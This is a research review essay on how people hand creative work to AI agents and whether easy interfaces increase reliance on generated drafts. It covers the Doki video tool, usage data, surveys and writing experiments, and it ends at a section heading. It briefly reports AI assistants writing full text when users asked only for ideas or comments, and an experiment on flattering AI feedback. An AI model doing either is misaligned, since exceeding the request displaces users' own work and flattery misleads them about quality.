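# Handing creative work to AI agents and how ease of use affects reliance on generated drafts

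## What people hand to AI and what it means to rely on it

AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks from a short instruction. In creative work, they draft scripts, plan shots, and make images and video, and the user decides how much of the result to keep. Older writing tools suggested a word or corrected a sentence, but an agent can produce a complete first draft before the user has decided much beyond the subject.

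*A Text-Native Interface for Generative Video Authoring* (Liu, Dontcheva and Li, 2026) describes one such exchange in Doki, an experimental video tool from Adobe's research division. The user types one line into a sidebar asking for an anime-style story about a corgi going to an airport and boarding a plane. The agent writes a document with separate definitions for the dog, the setting and the visual style, followed by two paragraphs describing the opening shots. The user can then have Doki turn each description into a still picture, and each picture into a video clip.

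The user's line specified only a dog, a trip and a look. The agent decided everything else in one step, including what the corgi looks like, what sort of airport this is, how many shots the story needs and what happens in each. Every later shot that refers to the corgi uses the agent's description of it, and if the user then asks for a cat in New York instead, the agent revises all the definitions and shots to match. Even people who write their own shots in Doki hand over some of the wording, because a language model rephrases each description before it goes to the image generator.

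### Four steps of delegation

The amount of work a person hands to AI with one instruction falls roughly into four levels: the next words, a passage, a whole draft or a whole project.

An autocomplete tool suggests the next few words of a sentence a person has begun. The person knows roughly where the sentence is going and either accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. A person can also ask for a passage, which is one bounded piece such as a paragraph or a picture, and fit it into a work whose shape they have already decided. A single chat answer is often this size. A typical request to Doki's inline agent, which appears only when the user selects some text, is also this size. For example, the user might select one paragraph and ask for background music there.

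The corgi document is a whole draft, because the person supplied an idea and got back characters, an order of events and wording together. In a whole project, the agent also carries out the later stages, from script to shots to finished film. It chooses what moves from each stage to the next, and the person may look only at the end.

As people hand more of a creative task to AI, the result contains more choices that they did not make and may never notice. Someone who accepts a suggested word has looked at that word. In a finished clip, a decision about the script is harder to see because several layers of later work depend on it, and changing it means redoing them.

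The steps describe kinds of requests, and one tool can handle several of them. A chat assistant will write a whole screenplay if asked. Still, people seem to ask for different amounts in different products. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) draws on the company's records of how people use its model Claude. It rates how much people left Claude to decide in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translations and calculations score low, while websites, games and presentations score high.

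The contrast between products is clearest for blog posts and articles. In the chat app and Cowork, an agent product that Anthropic counts together with chat, the median conversation that produces one takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt, although the requests are similar. Across all kinds of output, Claude Code scores 0.37 points higher for autonomy, and Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of that gap to people delegating the same tasks more fully. Claude Code's more frequent use of the strongest models doesn't fully explain the difference, because a gap of 0.26 points remains among conversations that used the same mid-range model, Sonnet.

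We would expect this pattern if the interface affects how much people hand over, but it is weak evidence because people choose which product to use. Someone who wants a finished post without discussion may choose Claude Code for that reason, and people who write blog posts in a coding tool are probably unusual in other ways too.

Claude Code and Cowork are in everyday use in late 2026, and Anthropic reports that Claude can work in them for hours on its own. Claude Code can therefore write an article or build a website from one instruction. *Air has built an agent for creative tasks*, a sponsored article in It's Nice That, presents Air's agent for creative teams as a way to avoid tedious hunts for files, which Air itself found take up a fifth of a creative's day. Handing over that search doesn't change the content of the piece unless the person stops checking for what the search missed.

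### Delegation, reliance and over-reliance

Delegation means giving the AI part of the work, whether or not anyone uses the result. Reliance means letting the AI's output determine what ends up in the finished work. Over-reliance is reliance that leaves people worse off by their own standards, for example because they missed an error, left out something they meant to say, or lost a skill they wanted to keep.

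People can delegate a lot of work to an AI agent and still use little of what it produces. Suppose a documentary maker can't decide whether to open her film with a factory closing or with a family at breakfast. She has an agent draft both versions in full, with a script and a picture for every shot. She looks through them, chooses the breakfast, and throws all the material away before she starts filming. She has delegated the whole project twice, and almost nothing the agent made reaches the film. This was sensible because the drafts took little effort to produce and she was well able to judge them.

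A month later, while writing the narration, she asks a chat assistant what year the factory closed. The answer is wrong, but she records it without checking, and people who used to work there see the film. She delegated only one small fact, but this was over-reliance because she cared most about getting the facts right.

Keeping everything the agent generates can be fine too. Someone who uses an agent to make the corgi film for a child's birthday and changes nothing has relied on it completely. But if the film was only meant to make the child laugh, and it does, that person isn't obviously worse off.

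Defining over-reliance by people's own standards makes it hard to count. A company's usage logs record what people asked for, which is evidence about delegation. To study reliance, a researcher also needs the finished piece, for instance to measure how much of its text matches what the AI wrote. To study over-reliance, the researcher has to know what the person was trying to do. Almost all the large-scale figures are about delegation or something broader, such as whether a person uses AI at all.

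### How many creative workers use AI, and for what

Most creatives now use AI, although estimates of how often differ a lot. The highest estimate of daily use comes from Envato, a seller of creative assets and AI tools that Shutterstock owns. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026), a sponsored article, reports the results of Envato's survey of 1,033 creatives in 103 countries and territories. In the survey, 87% use AI at work at least occasionally and 58% use it every day, up from 49% a year earlier. More than a third of the AI users regularly use agentic tools, which Envato did not ask about in 2025. The share who actively avoid AI also rose, from 3% to 8%.

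Adobe, which also sells AI tools, reported a much lower figure. *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), a survey Adobe commissioned of nearly 2,000 professional and other creatives in the US, the UK and Japan, put daily use at 38%. The gap may be partly due to who answered. Shutterstock's president told May that the Envato survey grew out of what he was seeing among Envato's users, and if many respondents were customers, they already shop for such tools. The two surveys also covered different countries.

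We can learn little from daily use about how much of a job the AI does. Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026) has a slightly better measure, the share of projects that involve AI. Adobe and the research firm Advanis surveyed more than 400 creative professionals in March 2026, and on average they used AI on more than 40% of their projects. But using AI on a project could mean generating a storyboard or retouching one photograph.

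The breakdown by task suggests that much of this use never produces a draft. In Adobe's three-country survey, the top two tasks were researching references and inspiration (85.8% used AI for this) and brainstorming (83.3%). Asking AI to look for references is delegation, but nothing the AI wrote or drew has to appear in the piece. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work*, which also draws on task-level data from creatives, found that they used AI mostly early on, when looking for ideas, and in post-production, after the main decisions. The creatives interviewed for *Generative AI in the creative sector*, an undated study on the website of Massey University in New Zealand, used AI most for low-value administrative work and then for ideas. They were wary of putting its output into final production without careful review.

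When surveys ask about handing over more than that, people want to keep control of the work. The largest survey, Adobe's *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026), covers more than 16,000 people in eight countries who publish online several times a month and earn money from it. Adobe paid for the survey, which The Harris Poll helped run in May 2026. It excluded people with full-time jobs in traditional creative roles, so it describes a different population from the surveys above. Among those who had at least tried creative AI, 75% called it integrated or essential to how they work.

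In the same survey, 85% said that the final creative decision should always stay with the creator. A creator could meet that condition while approving everything an agent produces. Respondents were more specific about what would make them comfortable giving an agent more independence: 44% chose being able to review, edit or undo at any point, 37% wanted to see what the agent is doing and why, and 34% wanted clear limits on the data and tools it can reach.

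Uppbeat, a platform for creative assets, surveyed 1,792 creative professionals. Nearly 60% were willing to use AI tools in their work, but only 6.7% considered fully AI-generated content acceptable, according to Interspace Music's *Uppbeat Creator Report 2026*.

### New text and edits to existing text

Asking AI to write a new script and asking it to tidy up one the user has written are both delegation, but the second starts from the user's own ideas. A 2025 study by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming analysed 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they had supplied, and in about one-third they asked for new text, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Writing made up 40% of messages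 at work, and the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard took the split between editing and new text to mean that the average professional uses ChatGPT more as an editor than as a ghostwriter.

That may be right for office correspondence, but it is a poor guide to creative work, because fiction accounted for just 1.4% of the conversations, according to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, a news account of the study. The data are also from 2025, when agents were less common. "Modify" is also a broad category. A person who pastes in a rough page and asks for a better one may keep a version that contains none of their own sentences.

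OpenAI's newer figures sort messages differently, so they do not settle the question. *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "asking" as seeking information, "doing" as wanting an output or a completed task, and "expressing" as sharing a view or feeling without wanting anything back. *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, but "doing" includes both editing and writing from scratch. The same release put multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, at 7.8% of messages, still behind writing. These figures cover only individual accounts and exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they miss some of the heaviest delegation.

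Anthropic looked at what each chat and Cowork conversation produced. More than 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, and these were mostly for fan fiction, worldbuilding and poetry. The 13% that were for work mostly produced scripts for short videos, screenplays and speeches. By contrast, 81% of blog posts and articles were for work.

Anthropic also separates automated use, where the person contributes little beyond the instruction, from collaborative use. Collaborative use made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. This split does not match the one between new text and edits either. Asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual counts as automated, even though the user wrote the email.

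### How much of the output people keep

The best figure on this comes from outside creative work. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a July 2026 poll of 1,106 employed US adults that Ipsos (2026) ran for the group. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling addresses, so the poll should represent the working population better than the trade surveys represent creative workers. The poll asked about ten common knowledge-work tasks, such as analysing data, reading documents and keeping records.

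One in five respondents said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. This figure excludes tasks that people once did themselves and now hand to AI. AI rarely took over a whole task and usually helped with only part of one. Workers reported saving time in 37% of the cases where AI did part of a task, compared with 53% where it did most or all of it.

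Epoch AI found that workers used 66% of the AI's outputs with minor edits or none, though only 6% went through with no changes at all. Workers heavily reworked or redid 5%. Adobe's online creators seem more demanding, since 57% said that what they get from creative AI typically needs moderate or extensive editing before they can share it. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI counted outputs and asked what workers had done with them, while Adobe counted people and asked what their outputs usually need, a question that encourages creators to stress their own contribution.

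People who make only small edits to a draft can also differ widely in how much they check it. One worker might read a summary against the original, find it accurate and change a comma, while another changes the comma without opening the original. Both would give Epoch AI the same answer, although only the second trusted the summary without checking it.

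## Deciding which parts of the work to hand over

Before a person can accept or edit a draft, they have to decide what to ask the AI for. Most writing requests are for ideas, finished text, or comments on something the person has already written. Someone making a three-minute film about a local swimming pool could ask for ten ways to open it, ask for the whole narration, or write the narration and ask where it drags.

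What the filmmaker asks for affects what ends up in the film if they do no further work. A finished narration can go straight in, but a list of openings can't, so somebody still has to write one. If the filmmaker ignores a comment, their own sentence stays. Asking for text also changes the work that remains. *PeerPen* (2026) describes an AI writing aid for people who support each other in online mental health communities. When the tool supplied the text and people edited it, several felt like proofreaders rather than authors.

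A chat assistant will often write up an idea as a full paragraph when the user only wanted the idea, or add a rewrite when the user only wanted comments.

### Why writers delegate

*Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 writers who had all used ChatGPT, including novelists, academics, a poet and a screenwriter. How much they were willing to hand over depended on their available time, the importance of the piece, their confidence in their own skills, and their trust in the AI.

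When they were short of time, two of the writers gave ChatGPT rough bullet points to turn into prose. Another would give it almost all the work on an unimportant email, but on an important project would treat it like an editor whose changes they could reject. A hobbyist fantasy writer wanted help describing settings, which they weren't good at, but wrote the dialogue and the characters' thoughts themselves. A writer who disliked ChatGPT's style found something to quibble with in every paragraph, and felt the work remained entirely their own.

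Handing over weak spots is the most awkward of these. Help is most useful there, but someone who can't write a good description of a castle may not be able to tell whether the AI's is any good. Someone who delegates only to save time can judge the result, but may not have time to check it. Weak spots seem safest to delegate when the result is much easier to judge than to produce, as with spelling.

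The writers also wanted to keep whatever they saw as their main contribution. For academic and other non-fiction writers this was usually the ideas, and for fiction writers it was the sentences. One interviewee, who wrote both literary novels and research papers, was happy to delegate most of the write-up of a paper but not the sentences of a novel. So the stages that are safe to hand over can vary between projects, even for one person.

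Research tools don't match these preferences very well. Reza and colleagues also reviewed 109 papers on AI-assisted writing. Half of the systems for creative writing helped write the text, the part of the work that fiction writers most wanted to keep for themselves, and only a tenth specialised in critical feedback. One researcher did all the sorting, so the proportions are rough.

All these reasons are self-reported, and experiments on the importance of a piece support them less than we might expect. In *Between the Spark and the System*, Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues had 400 people play journalists and write about either a shortage of teachers or pineapple on pizza. People who edited an AI draft felt less ownership than people who wrote the article and had the AI polish it, and the topic did not detectably change this gap. But participants rated the teacher article only slightly more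 meaningful than the pizza one, and they could not choose how to use the AI. The experiment therefore tests how delegation feels, so people might still delegate less when they care more about a piece.

### When people can ask for anything

In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) let people use ChatGPT however they liked and logged everything they typed. The 360 participants, mostly economics students in Venice, had about 15 minutes to write roughly 150 words on what they would create if they could create something with their thoughts. The researchers randomly selected 212 of them to have access to ChatGPT. Four outside raters, who didn't know which writers had access to AI, scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10.

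About 49 participants with access to the tool never sent a query. The share ranged from 18% to 32%, depending on how the researchers paid them.

Access to ChatGPT raised scores by about 0.3 points on average. People who used it scored 0.41 points higher than those without access, while people who had access but didn't use it did no better than those without. Existing differences between users and non-users, such as writing ability, probably explain little of the 0.41-point gap. If access helps only the people who use it, the average gain of 0.299 implies a gain of about 0.39 for the 77% of people with access who used it, which is close to 0.41.

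The number of queries is harder to interpret. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores, in which the contribution of q queries is

0.269q − 0.017q²

The curve peaks at about eight queries, where its slope, 0.269 − 2 × 0.017q, is zero. On this curve, compared with making none, one query adds about 0.25 points, three add 0.65 and eight add 1.06, but twelve add only 0.78.

This doesn't mean that a writer should aim for eight queries. Participants chose how many to send, and someone may have sent twelve because the first eleven answers were useless. In that case, trouble with the piece caused the extra queries, and stopping at eight would not have helped. Participants with access also averaged only about three queries, so the peak probably depends on a few people. And a curve of this shape has to fall after its peak, even if the real scores merely stopped rising.

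An experiment that assigns the amount of use avoids the first problem. Huang (2025), in *Unlocking creativity with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 139 business professionals and then with 319 working adults, and found that moderate use of ChatGPT led to more creative work than very little or a lot. One version of the instructions in the supplement, *Goldilocks Effect of AI on Creativity*, gave people 15 minutes to brainstorm and write an email explaining their best idea, and told them to use ChatGPT no more than once. The results make it more believable that too much use can hurt, although the best number of uses may differ between a business idea and a short essay.

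### Asking for ideas often brings the text too

People could ask ChatGPT for an idea and then do the writing themselves. To see whether this helped, Atzori and colleagues had an AI model read the queries and identify participants who had asked for an idea at least once. Depending on the payment scheme, these were 39% to 48% of the participants with access to ChatGPT. The researchers then measured text overlap, or how much the finished piece matched what ChatGPT had written, on a scale from 0 to 1.

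The study used a mediation analysis, which splits the link between idea requests and scores into two paths. In the indirect path, people who ask for ideas use more of the AI's wording, and pieces with more of its wording score higher. The direct path is whatever link remains after accounting for how much of the AI's wording people used.

With the full set of controls, asking for an idea was associated with 0.303 more overlap, and a one-point increase in overlap was associated with 0.848 more points of creativity. Multiplying these gives 0.257 points for the indirect path. The direct path was 0.188, with a standard error of 0.237, so it isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

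The researchers conclude that AI ideas help mainly because people go on to use the AI's text. That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. A rough 95% range for the direct effect, which doesn't depend on using the text, runs from −0.28 to 0.65, so it could be larger than the indirect effect, which does. The researchers describe the indirect effect as significant, but it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in this version of the analysis. It passes when they use a graded measure of how clearly each person asked for an idea. The study also didn't randomly assign people to ask for ideas or keep the text, and a participant who wanted to finish quickly might have done both.

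The link between asking for ideas and using the text is much firmer than the link to scores, and it matters more for someone deciding what to delegate. A person who means to hand over only the idea may well keep the wording too. Asking for a list of one-line options makes this less likely because it leaves little text to keep.

Other experiments had mixed results on whether using more of the AI's work improves the final piece. According to Atzori and colleagues, Chen and Chan (2024) found no benefit for people writing advertisements when the AI could act only as a ghostwriter. Zhu and Zou (2026) found that pieces scored lower when the AI had introduced more of their key words. In the Venice experiment, more AI wording was associated with higher scores.

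Whether AI helps with creative work may depend partly on how people use it. MIT Sloan (2025) describes a field experiment with 250 employees in which access to ChatGPT raised creativity ratings for those who planned their work, monitored their progress and changed their approach when necessary, but did little or nothing for the others.

The raters in Venice judged only how creative each text was, so a high score doesn't rule out over-reliance.

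In the experiment, participants who had used AI more often in the previous year were more likely to use it and kept more of its text, while those with more books at home were less likely to use it and kept less. Some participants earned more for a more creative text and others had the same chance of a fixed prize whatever they wrote, but the researchers found no clear difference in how much the groups used ChatGPT. The writers whom Reza and colleagues interviewed said they delegated less when the stakes were high, but they were talking about work they cared about, and a few euros may not have the same effect.

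### Authors who wanted to delegate less

If using AI makes people more likely to use it again, they might keep delegating more. Users of Doki, the experimental video tool, did delegate more over time, but a study of comic authors found that many wanted to delegate less.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path*, watched 16 digital comic authors draft a comic about school. The participants developed a storyline and designed a character with ChatGPT 3.5, then drew the character with the image generator Midjourney. At each step, the researchers placed them on a five-level scale. At the top level, an author accepts everything the AI makes. At the four levels below, in descending order, the author changes the AI's output slightly, reworks it to fit their own idea, uses the AI only to evaluate their own idea, or doesn't use it at all.

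At every step, more than half of the authors were on the top two levels. This didn't save them much time. On the storyline, authors on the top two levels averaged 530 seconds and those in the middle averaged 548.

After each step, the researchers asked the authors how they would like to use AI for that step in future. Sixteen authors each did three steps, and in 28 of those 48 cases the author changed how much they wanted to delegate. They wanted to delegate less in 23 cases and more in five. The study's headline result is that about 60% of authors changed how much they delegated, but that figure is the share of cases, not of authors.

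Ten authors said they had lost agency, meaning they were following the AI rather than thinking for themselves. One wondered, "Do I even need to do anything?" Ten found the AI's output unoriginal. The most common complaint, from 13 authors, was that it took too much work to change their prompts until the result matched what they had in mind. Newer tools follow instructions much better than the versions in this study, so that complaint may apply less now, though they might do less for the authors who felt they had stopped thinking.

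This is evidence that people can react against delegating a lot, but it doesn't show that they went on to delegate less, because the researchers compared what authors did in one session with what they said they wanted to do later. The researchers had also told the authors to use AI for every step, so some of the drop may just be people planning to go back to their normal habits. Of the seven authors who, by the researchers' measure, trusted the AI too much on the storyline, only four wanted to delegate less afterwards.

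For *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and Cao (2026) interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. Many of the painters resisted AI at first, to protect their originality and their claim to the work. Later they began to delegate limited jobs such as references, backgrounds, rough sketches and drafts to show clients. Some eventually reconsidered the whole division of work, including what should stay theirs. Delegation grew, but from a low starting point and mostly within limits the painters had set.

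The two studies' findings are reasonably consistent. The comic authors started by handing over nearly everything and wanted to hand over less, while the painters handed over almost nothing at first and more later. When the researchers asked the comic authors what AI should do in future, nine wanted it to save them time looking for references, and seven wanted it to take on repetitive work such as outlining and colouring. Many of the painters ended up handing over similar work.

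### Asking for comments instead of text

The largest drops among the comic authors were the nine cases that went from the top two levels to the bottom two. In seven of these, the author still wanted to use AI, but only to evaluate their own ideas. This is the third kind of request, asking for comments. Two experiments have compared something like it with asking for text.

For *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) built a Word add-in that puts AI comments next to the passages they refer to. They had 22 university students each revise four sample essays from a college admissions test, two with the add-in and two with an ordinary chat window. With each tool, the students spent eight minutes fixing grammar, wording and style in one essay and eight minutes improving the argument and organisation of the other.

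| | Chat | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, fixing wording | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, reorganising | 186 | 69 |
| Share of the essay changed, fixing wording | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Agreement with "I am the main contributor" | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 52 | 81 |

The students pasted about as often with either tool, but they pasted much larger pieces with chat. One said of the chat version, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." When fixing the wording, chat users also changed over three times as much of the essay, including parts that did not need changing. The amount students changed did not clearly differ between the tools when they were reorganising the essay.

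The comments took much more mental effort, although the students found them no more frustrating and thought they did about equally well with both tools. Lou and colleagues see the extra effort as useful because it came from deciding on each change. But the students had no attachment to these essays and only eight minutes for each. Someone revising their own short story would probably be more reluctant to paste new text over it.

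In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on more personal writing. Their 401 participants wrote about what they were grateful for, either in a letter to a particular person or in a private reflection. For half, the AI suggested the next words whenever they paused for about a second. For the rest, it asked a question about what they were writing after 20 seconds of inactivity, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby. Like a comment, a question leaves the writing to the person.

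Participants found the suggested text easier to use than the questions. Those who got questions gave themselves more credit for the text on a slider from "me" to "AI", but a separate ownership questionnaire showed no clear difference. Both effects were small. Some of the difference in ease of use may come from software faults, since 16% of the question group said the assistant was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11% of the other group.

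On average, people accepted only 12% of the suggestions in letters and 18% in reflections. Those who accepted more felt that the text was less their own, but also rated the experience of using the tool more highly. The study doesn't show whether accepting suggestions reduced their sense of ownership, because people who already felt detached from the exercise might have accepted more.

The people who got questions were more likely to say that the AI had made them think more deeply (12% against 2%). But those who got suggested text had a larger rise in positive feelings, which was one aim of the exercise. For someone who mainly wants to feel better after writing, keeping every word their own may not matter much.

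There is less evidence on whether comments improve the finished piece. In an experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their own drafts after getting AI feedback, and quality rose by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The experiment compared styles of feedback with each other, from objective to very flattering, so some of the gain may have come from having a second go at the draft. Writers who got objective feedback added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who got mildly flattering feedback, but their final drafts were not detectably better.

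## Choosing how easy the tool should be

The students who revised essays from AI comments found it far more demanding than using a chat window. Many people choosing between the two would therefore probably pick the chat window. It is less clear that easier tools in general make people hand over more work and check it less. A tool can be easy in some ways and hard in others, and few experiments have changed only one of these aspects at a time.

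The best-known version of the idea comes from the study of Doki, the Adobe video tool that turned one line about a corgi into a script. The idea is a brief interpretation in a paper mostly about something else, so it helps to know what Doki is like to use and how people used it.

### How Doki turns a document into a video

Doki puts the whole video in a single text document, while most video editors have separate windows for the footage, the timeline and the sound. Each paragraph is a sequence, and each shot is usually a sentence. To add a shot, the user types a slash, picks "new shot" from a menu and writes what happens in it.

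Each definition has a name that starts with @ for characters, places and props, or # for qualities such as a visual style or camera movement. If the user changes the definition of @corgi, Doki marks every shot that includes the dog as out of date.

The still for each shot becomes the first frame of its clip, and Doki uses earlier stills as references so that the dog looks the same from shot to shot. The user can look at the still before paying for the clip. With two of the models Doki supports, a still costs $0.04 and a clip costs $3.20.

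Users can also write all of this themselves. The agents edit the same document, and Doki highlights their changes, so anyone who can read the script can see and rewrite them.

### What ten people did with Doki in a week

Liu and colleagues gave Doki to ten people, including two animators, a filmmaker, a software engineer and a programme manager. After an hour's introduction, the participants worked on their own for at least 50 minutes a day over five days, aiming to finish two or three videos. They filled in a short survey each day and gave an hour-long interview at the end. They submitted 46 videos, averaging 67 seconds each.

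Doki scored 81.2 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on which the average product scores 68. Nine of the ten participants called it very easy to use.

They also relied heavily on the agents. Eight said they began by having the AI write a first draft. Six of these used the agents almost throughout, often starting from a one-line idea and changing very little by hand. One of the heaviest users was a professional filmmaker who made some of the best videos in the study. A content creator said she didn't really read the scripts the agent wrote, but generated the pictures and checked them for anything that didn't match what she meant.

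Four participants described moving from manual work towards the AI over the week, but the two animators used no AI, according to the paper. This must mean they didn't use the agents, since every clip in Doki comes from a video generator.

Liu and colleagues thought the growing reliance came partly from trust and partly from the design. They wrote that "simplicity of interaction could encourage reliance," because working with the AI through text was so simple that people could find it natural to delegate more and more.

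### Did simplicity cause the reliance?

The study doesn't show whether people would have relied less on a more complicated tool, because nobody in it used one. Liu and colleagues had sensible reasons for leaving out a comparison. Existing video editors start from footage someone has already shot, so there was no obvious equivalent to test, and the researchers wanted to see what habits people formed over several days. That is a good way to learn how people use a new tool, but it can't separate the effect of the interface from other influences.

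Simplicity is also a poor explanation for the shift during the week, since Doki was as simple on the first day as on the last. The software engineer in the study said he felt able to use it almost immediately, but he wrote his first video largely by hand, combined handwriting with agent commands for the second, and by the last one was just typing commands to the agent. He may have come to trust the agent or learned what it was good at, and either could happen with a complicated tool too. The design may still have helped, because he also said that reading what the agent wrote had taught him how to use Doki.

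One of the animators, however, called the interface "perfect" and still didn't use the agents, because she wanted to create the story by herself. She gave Doki a usability score of 80, higher than the scores from three of the eight people who used the agents, including the filmmaker who made nearly everything with them. This is weak evidence from a study of ten people, but it suggests that what someone wants from the work can matter more than how easy it is to hand over.

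Four of the ten participants worked at Adobe, and seven already used generative AI when making videos, so the group was probably more willing than most to try the agents. They also had to finish two or three videos in five days, which gave them a reason to delegate unrelated to how easy the tool was to use.

Nine of the ten participants called Doki very easy to use, but nine also said that its output often failed to match their prompts, so they had to generate things repeatedly. At least eight participants must therefore have said both. They could easily make a video with Doki but had trouble getting the one they wanted.

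### Four costs of using a draft

To use AI output, a person may have to request it, insert it into their work, inspect it and correct it. Each step takes time and effort, and a tool can make one easier while another stays the same or gets harder.

In Doki, asking takes a line of text, and inserting takes no effort because the agent writes straight into the document. Inspecting the script and the stills is fairly easy, but inspecting the clips is slower and takes more effort. The difficulty of correcting varies a lot. Changing a word in the script takes a second, but moving a character to the left of the frame may take several attempts, because the user can only describe the change and generate the picture again.

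A single usability score combines all four. When people call a tool easy, they may mostly mean that it produced something quickly.

The effort each step takes should also affect a different kind of behaviour. If asking for AI material and inserting it are easy, more of it gets into the work. Whether it stays there unexamined depends more on how hard it is to inspect. And if correcting it is hard, someone can see exactly what is wrong and keep it anyway. The content creator in the Doki study tried to turn her own storybook into a video. She already had clear pictures in her mind and thought she could get perhaps 80% of what she had imagined. A person in that position may check everything and still end up with a video that isn't quite what she meant.

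### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the demands on a user's time interact. Suppose the filmmaker with the swimming pool documentary could write her narration in 60 minutes. If an agent writes it, she needs 20 minutes to check the draft and an average of 10 more to fix it. She also has to write the brief, which takes 35 minutes in one tool and 5 in another.

| Minutes | Tool with a long brief | Tool with a short brief |
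|---|---|---|
| Writing the brief | 35 | 5 |
| Checking the draft | 20 | 20 |
| Fixing the draft | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 65 | 35 |
| Compared with writing it herself | 5 lost | 25 saved |

Delegating loses her time with the long brief but saves her nearly half an hour with the short one. She breaks even when the brief takes 30 minutes, so a tool that cuts it from above 30 minutes to below should make her delegate more, even if its drafts are no better. So far, this supports the idea from the Doki study.

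She decides separately whether to check the draft, after it has arrived. By then she has already spent the time on the brief, whether it was 5 minutes or 35, so the only question is whether checking is worth another 20. She will be tempted to skip it if she expects to lose less than 20 extra minutes by fixing any faults later instead of now. For example, if she thinks there is a one in ten chance of a mistake that would take an extra two hours later, the expected loss is 12 minutes, and skipping looks sensible. If the same mistake would take an extra five hours, the expected loss is 30 minutes, and she should check.

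The length of the brief isn't part of that calculation. A tool that makes asking easier gives people a reason to delegate more, but no direct reason to check any given draft less.

There are some indirect reasons, though. If the short brief leads her to order six narrations instead of one, she has two hours of checking to do and may not have the time. She might also start delegating small jobs that were never worth a long brief, such as captions, and many of these won't be worth checking either. The share of drafts she checks would then fall even if she checked the narration as carefully as ever. Writing a long brief may also give her a better idea of what would count as a fault.

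A tool that is hard to use doesn't guarantee careful checking either. With the 35-minute brief, delegating the narration and checking the draft takes longer than writing it herself. She can save time with that tool only by skipping the check, so if she is using it to save time, she has probably decided not to check carefully.

### When people think checking is worth it

This way of thinking about over-reliance comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that over-reliance is often a choice, whereas many earlier researchers had treated it as a bias or a sign that people trusted AI too much. People weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain from a right answer, and accept the AI's answer when engaging doesn't seem worth it.

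They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Over-reliance meant accepting a wrong answer. The AI gave only its answer in some versions and also explained it in others. On easy mazes, the explanations made no difference to over-reliance. On harder mazes they reduced it, because following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

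These results support the worked example's claim that people check more when checking is easier and when mistakes matter more. None of the five studies changed how easy it was to ask, so they don't show whether easier asking leads to more delegation. Vasconcelos and colleagues also left out trust, which is one of the main rival explanations for what happened with Doki.

Unlike a maze, which has one right exit, a script can be wrong in ways that only its author would notice or mind. Still, the content creator's habit of skipping the script and looking at the pictures fits the account fairly well. She could judge a picture quickly, and it would often show whether the agent had misunderstood her, which was her main worry. But she wouldn't have found a weak ending by looking at the pictures.

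Whether people check a draft also depends on how likely they think it is to contain mistakes. A fluent narration may seem more reliable than it is, and after ten good drafts the eleventh may seem safe. The filmmaker would then stop checking, even though checking would take the same effort as before and a missed mistake would do as much harm.

### Suggestions of different sizes

In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues varied how much text people got each time they asked. Their 131 participants each wrote three short argumentative essays: one without AI, one with suggestions for the next sentence and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. In both AI versions, the writer pressed Tab to see up to five suggestions and Enter to insert one, but a paragraph suggestion could be five times as long as a sentence suggestion.

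| Compared with writing without AI | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Edits, from roughly 2,400 | 334 fewer | 795 fewer |
| Sense of ownership, out of 20 | 3.7 lower | 5.7 lower |
| Satisfaction with the essay, out of 20 | 2.1 lower | 1.9 lower |
| Quality, out of 7 | 0.29 lower | 0.18 higher |

The edit count includes everything people added as well as what they changed or deleted, so fewer edits don't necessarily mean that people checked less. Much of the drop may have come from people having less to type.

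The paragraph suggestions produced better essays than no AI, while the sentence suggestions produced worse ones. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that writers had to keep stopping to judge isolated sentences and lost track of the argument. If so, each short suggestion was easy to check, but the repeated checking hurt the essay as a whole. Reported workload did not clearly differ between the three versions.

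It's hard to say whether the paragraph version led to over-reliance. Raters preferred the essays written with it, but the people who wrote them were less satisfied. Scores rose mainly for people who didn't write regularly, by about half a point. Professional writers showed no detectable gain, although there were only about seven of them.

The experiment ran in 2023 with GPT-3, so the quality scores are mostly of historical interest. A current model would write much better sentences and paragraphs, and sentence suggestions might no longer make essays worse.

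### Text that inserts itself

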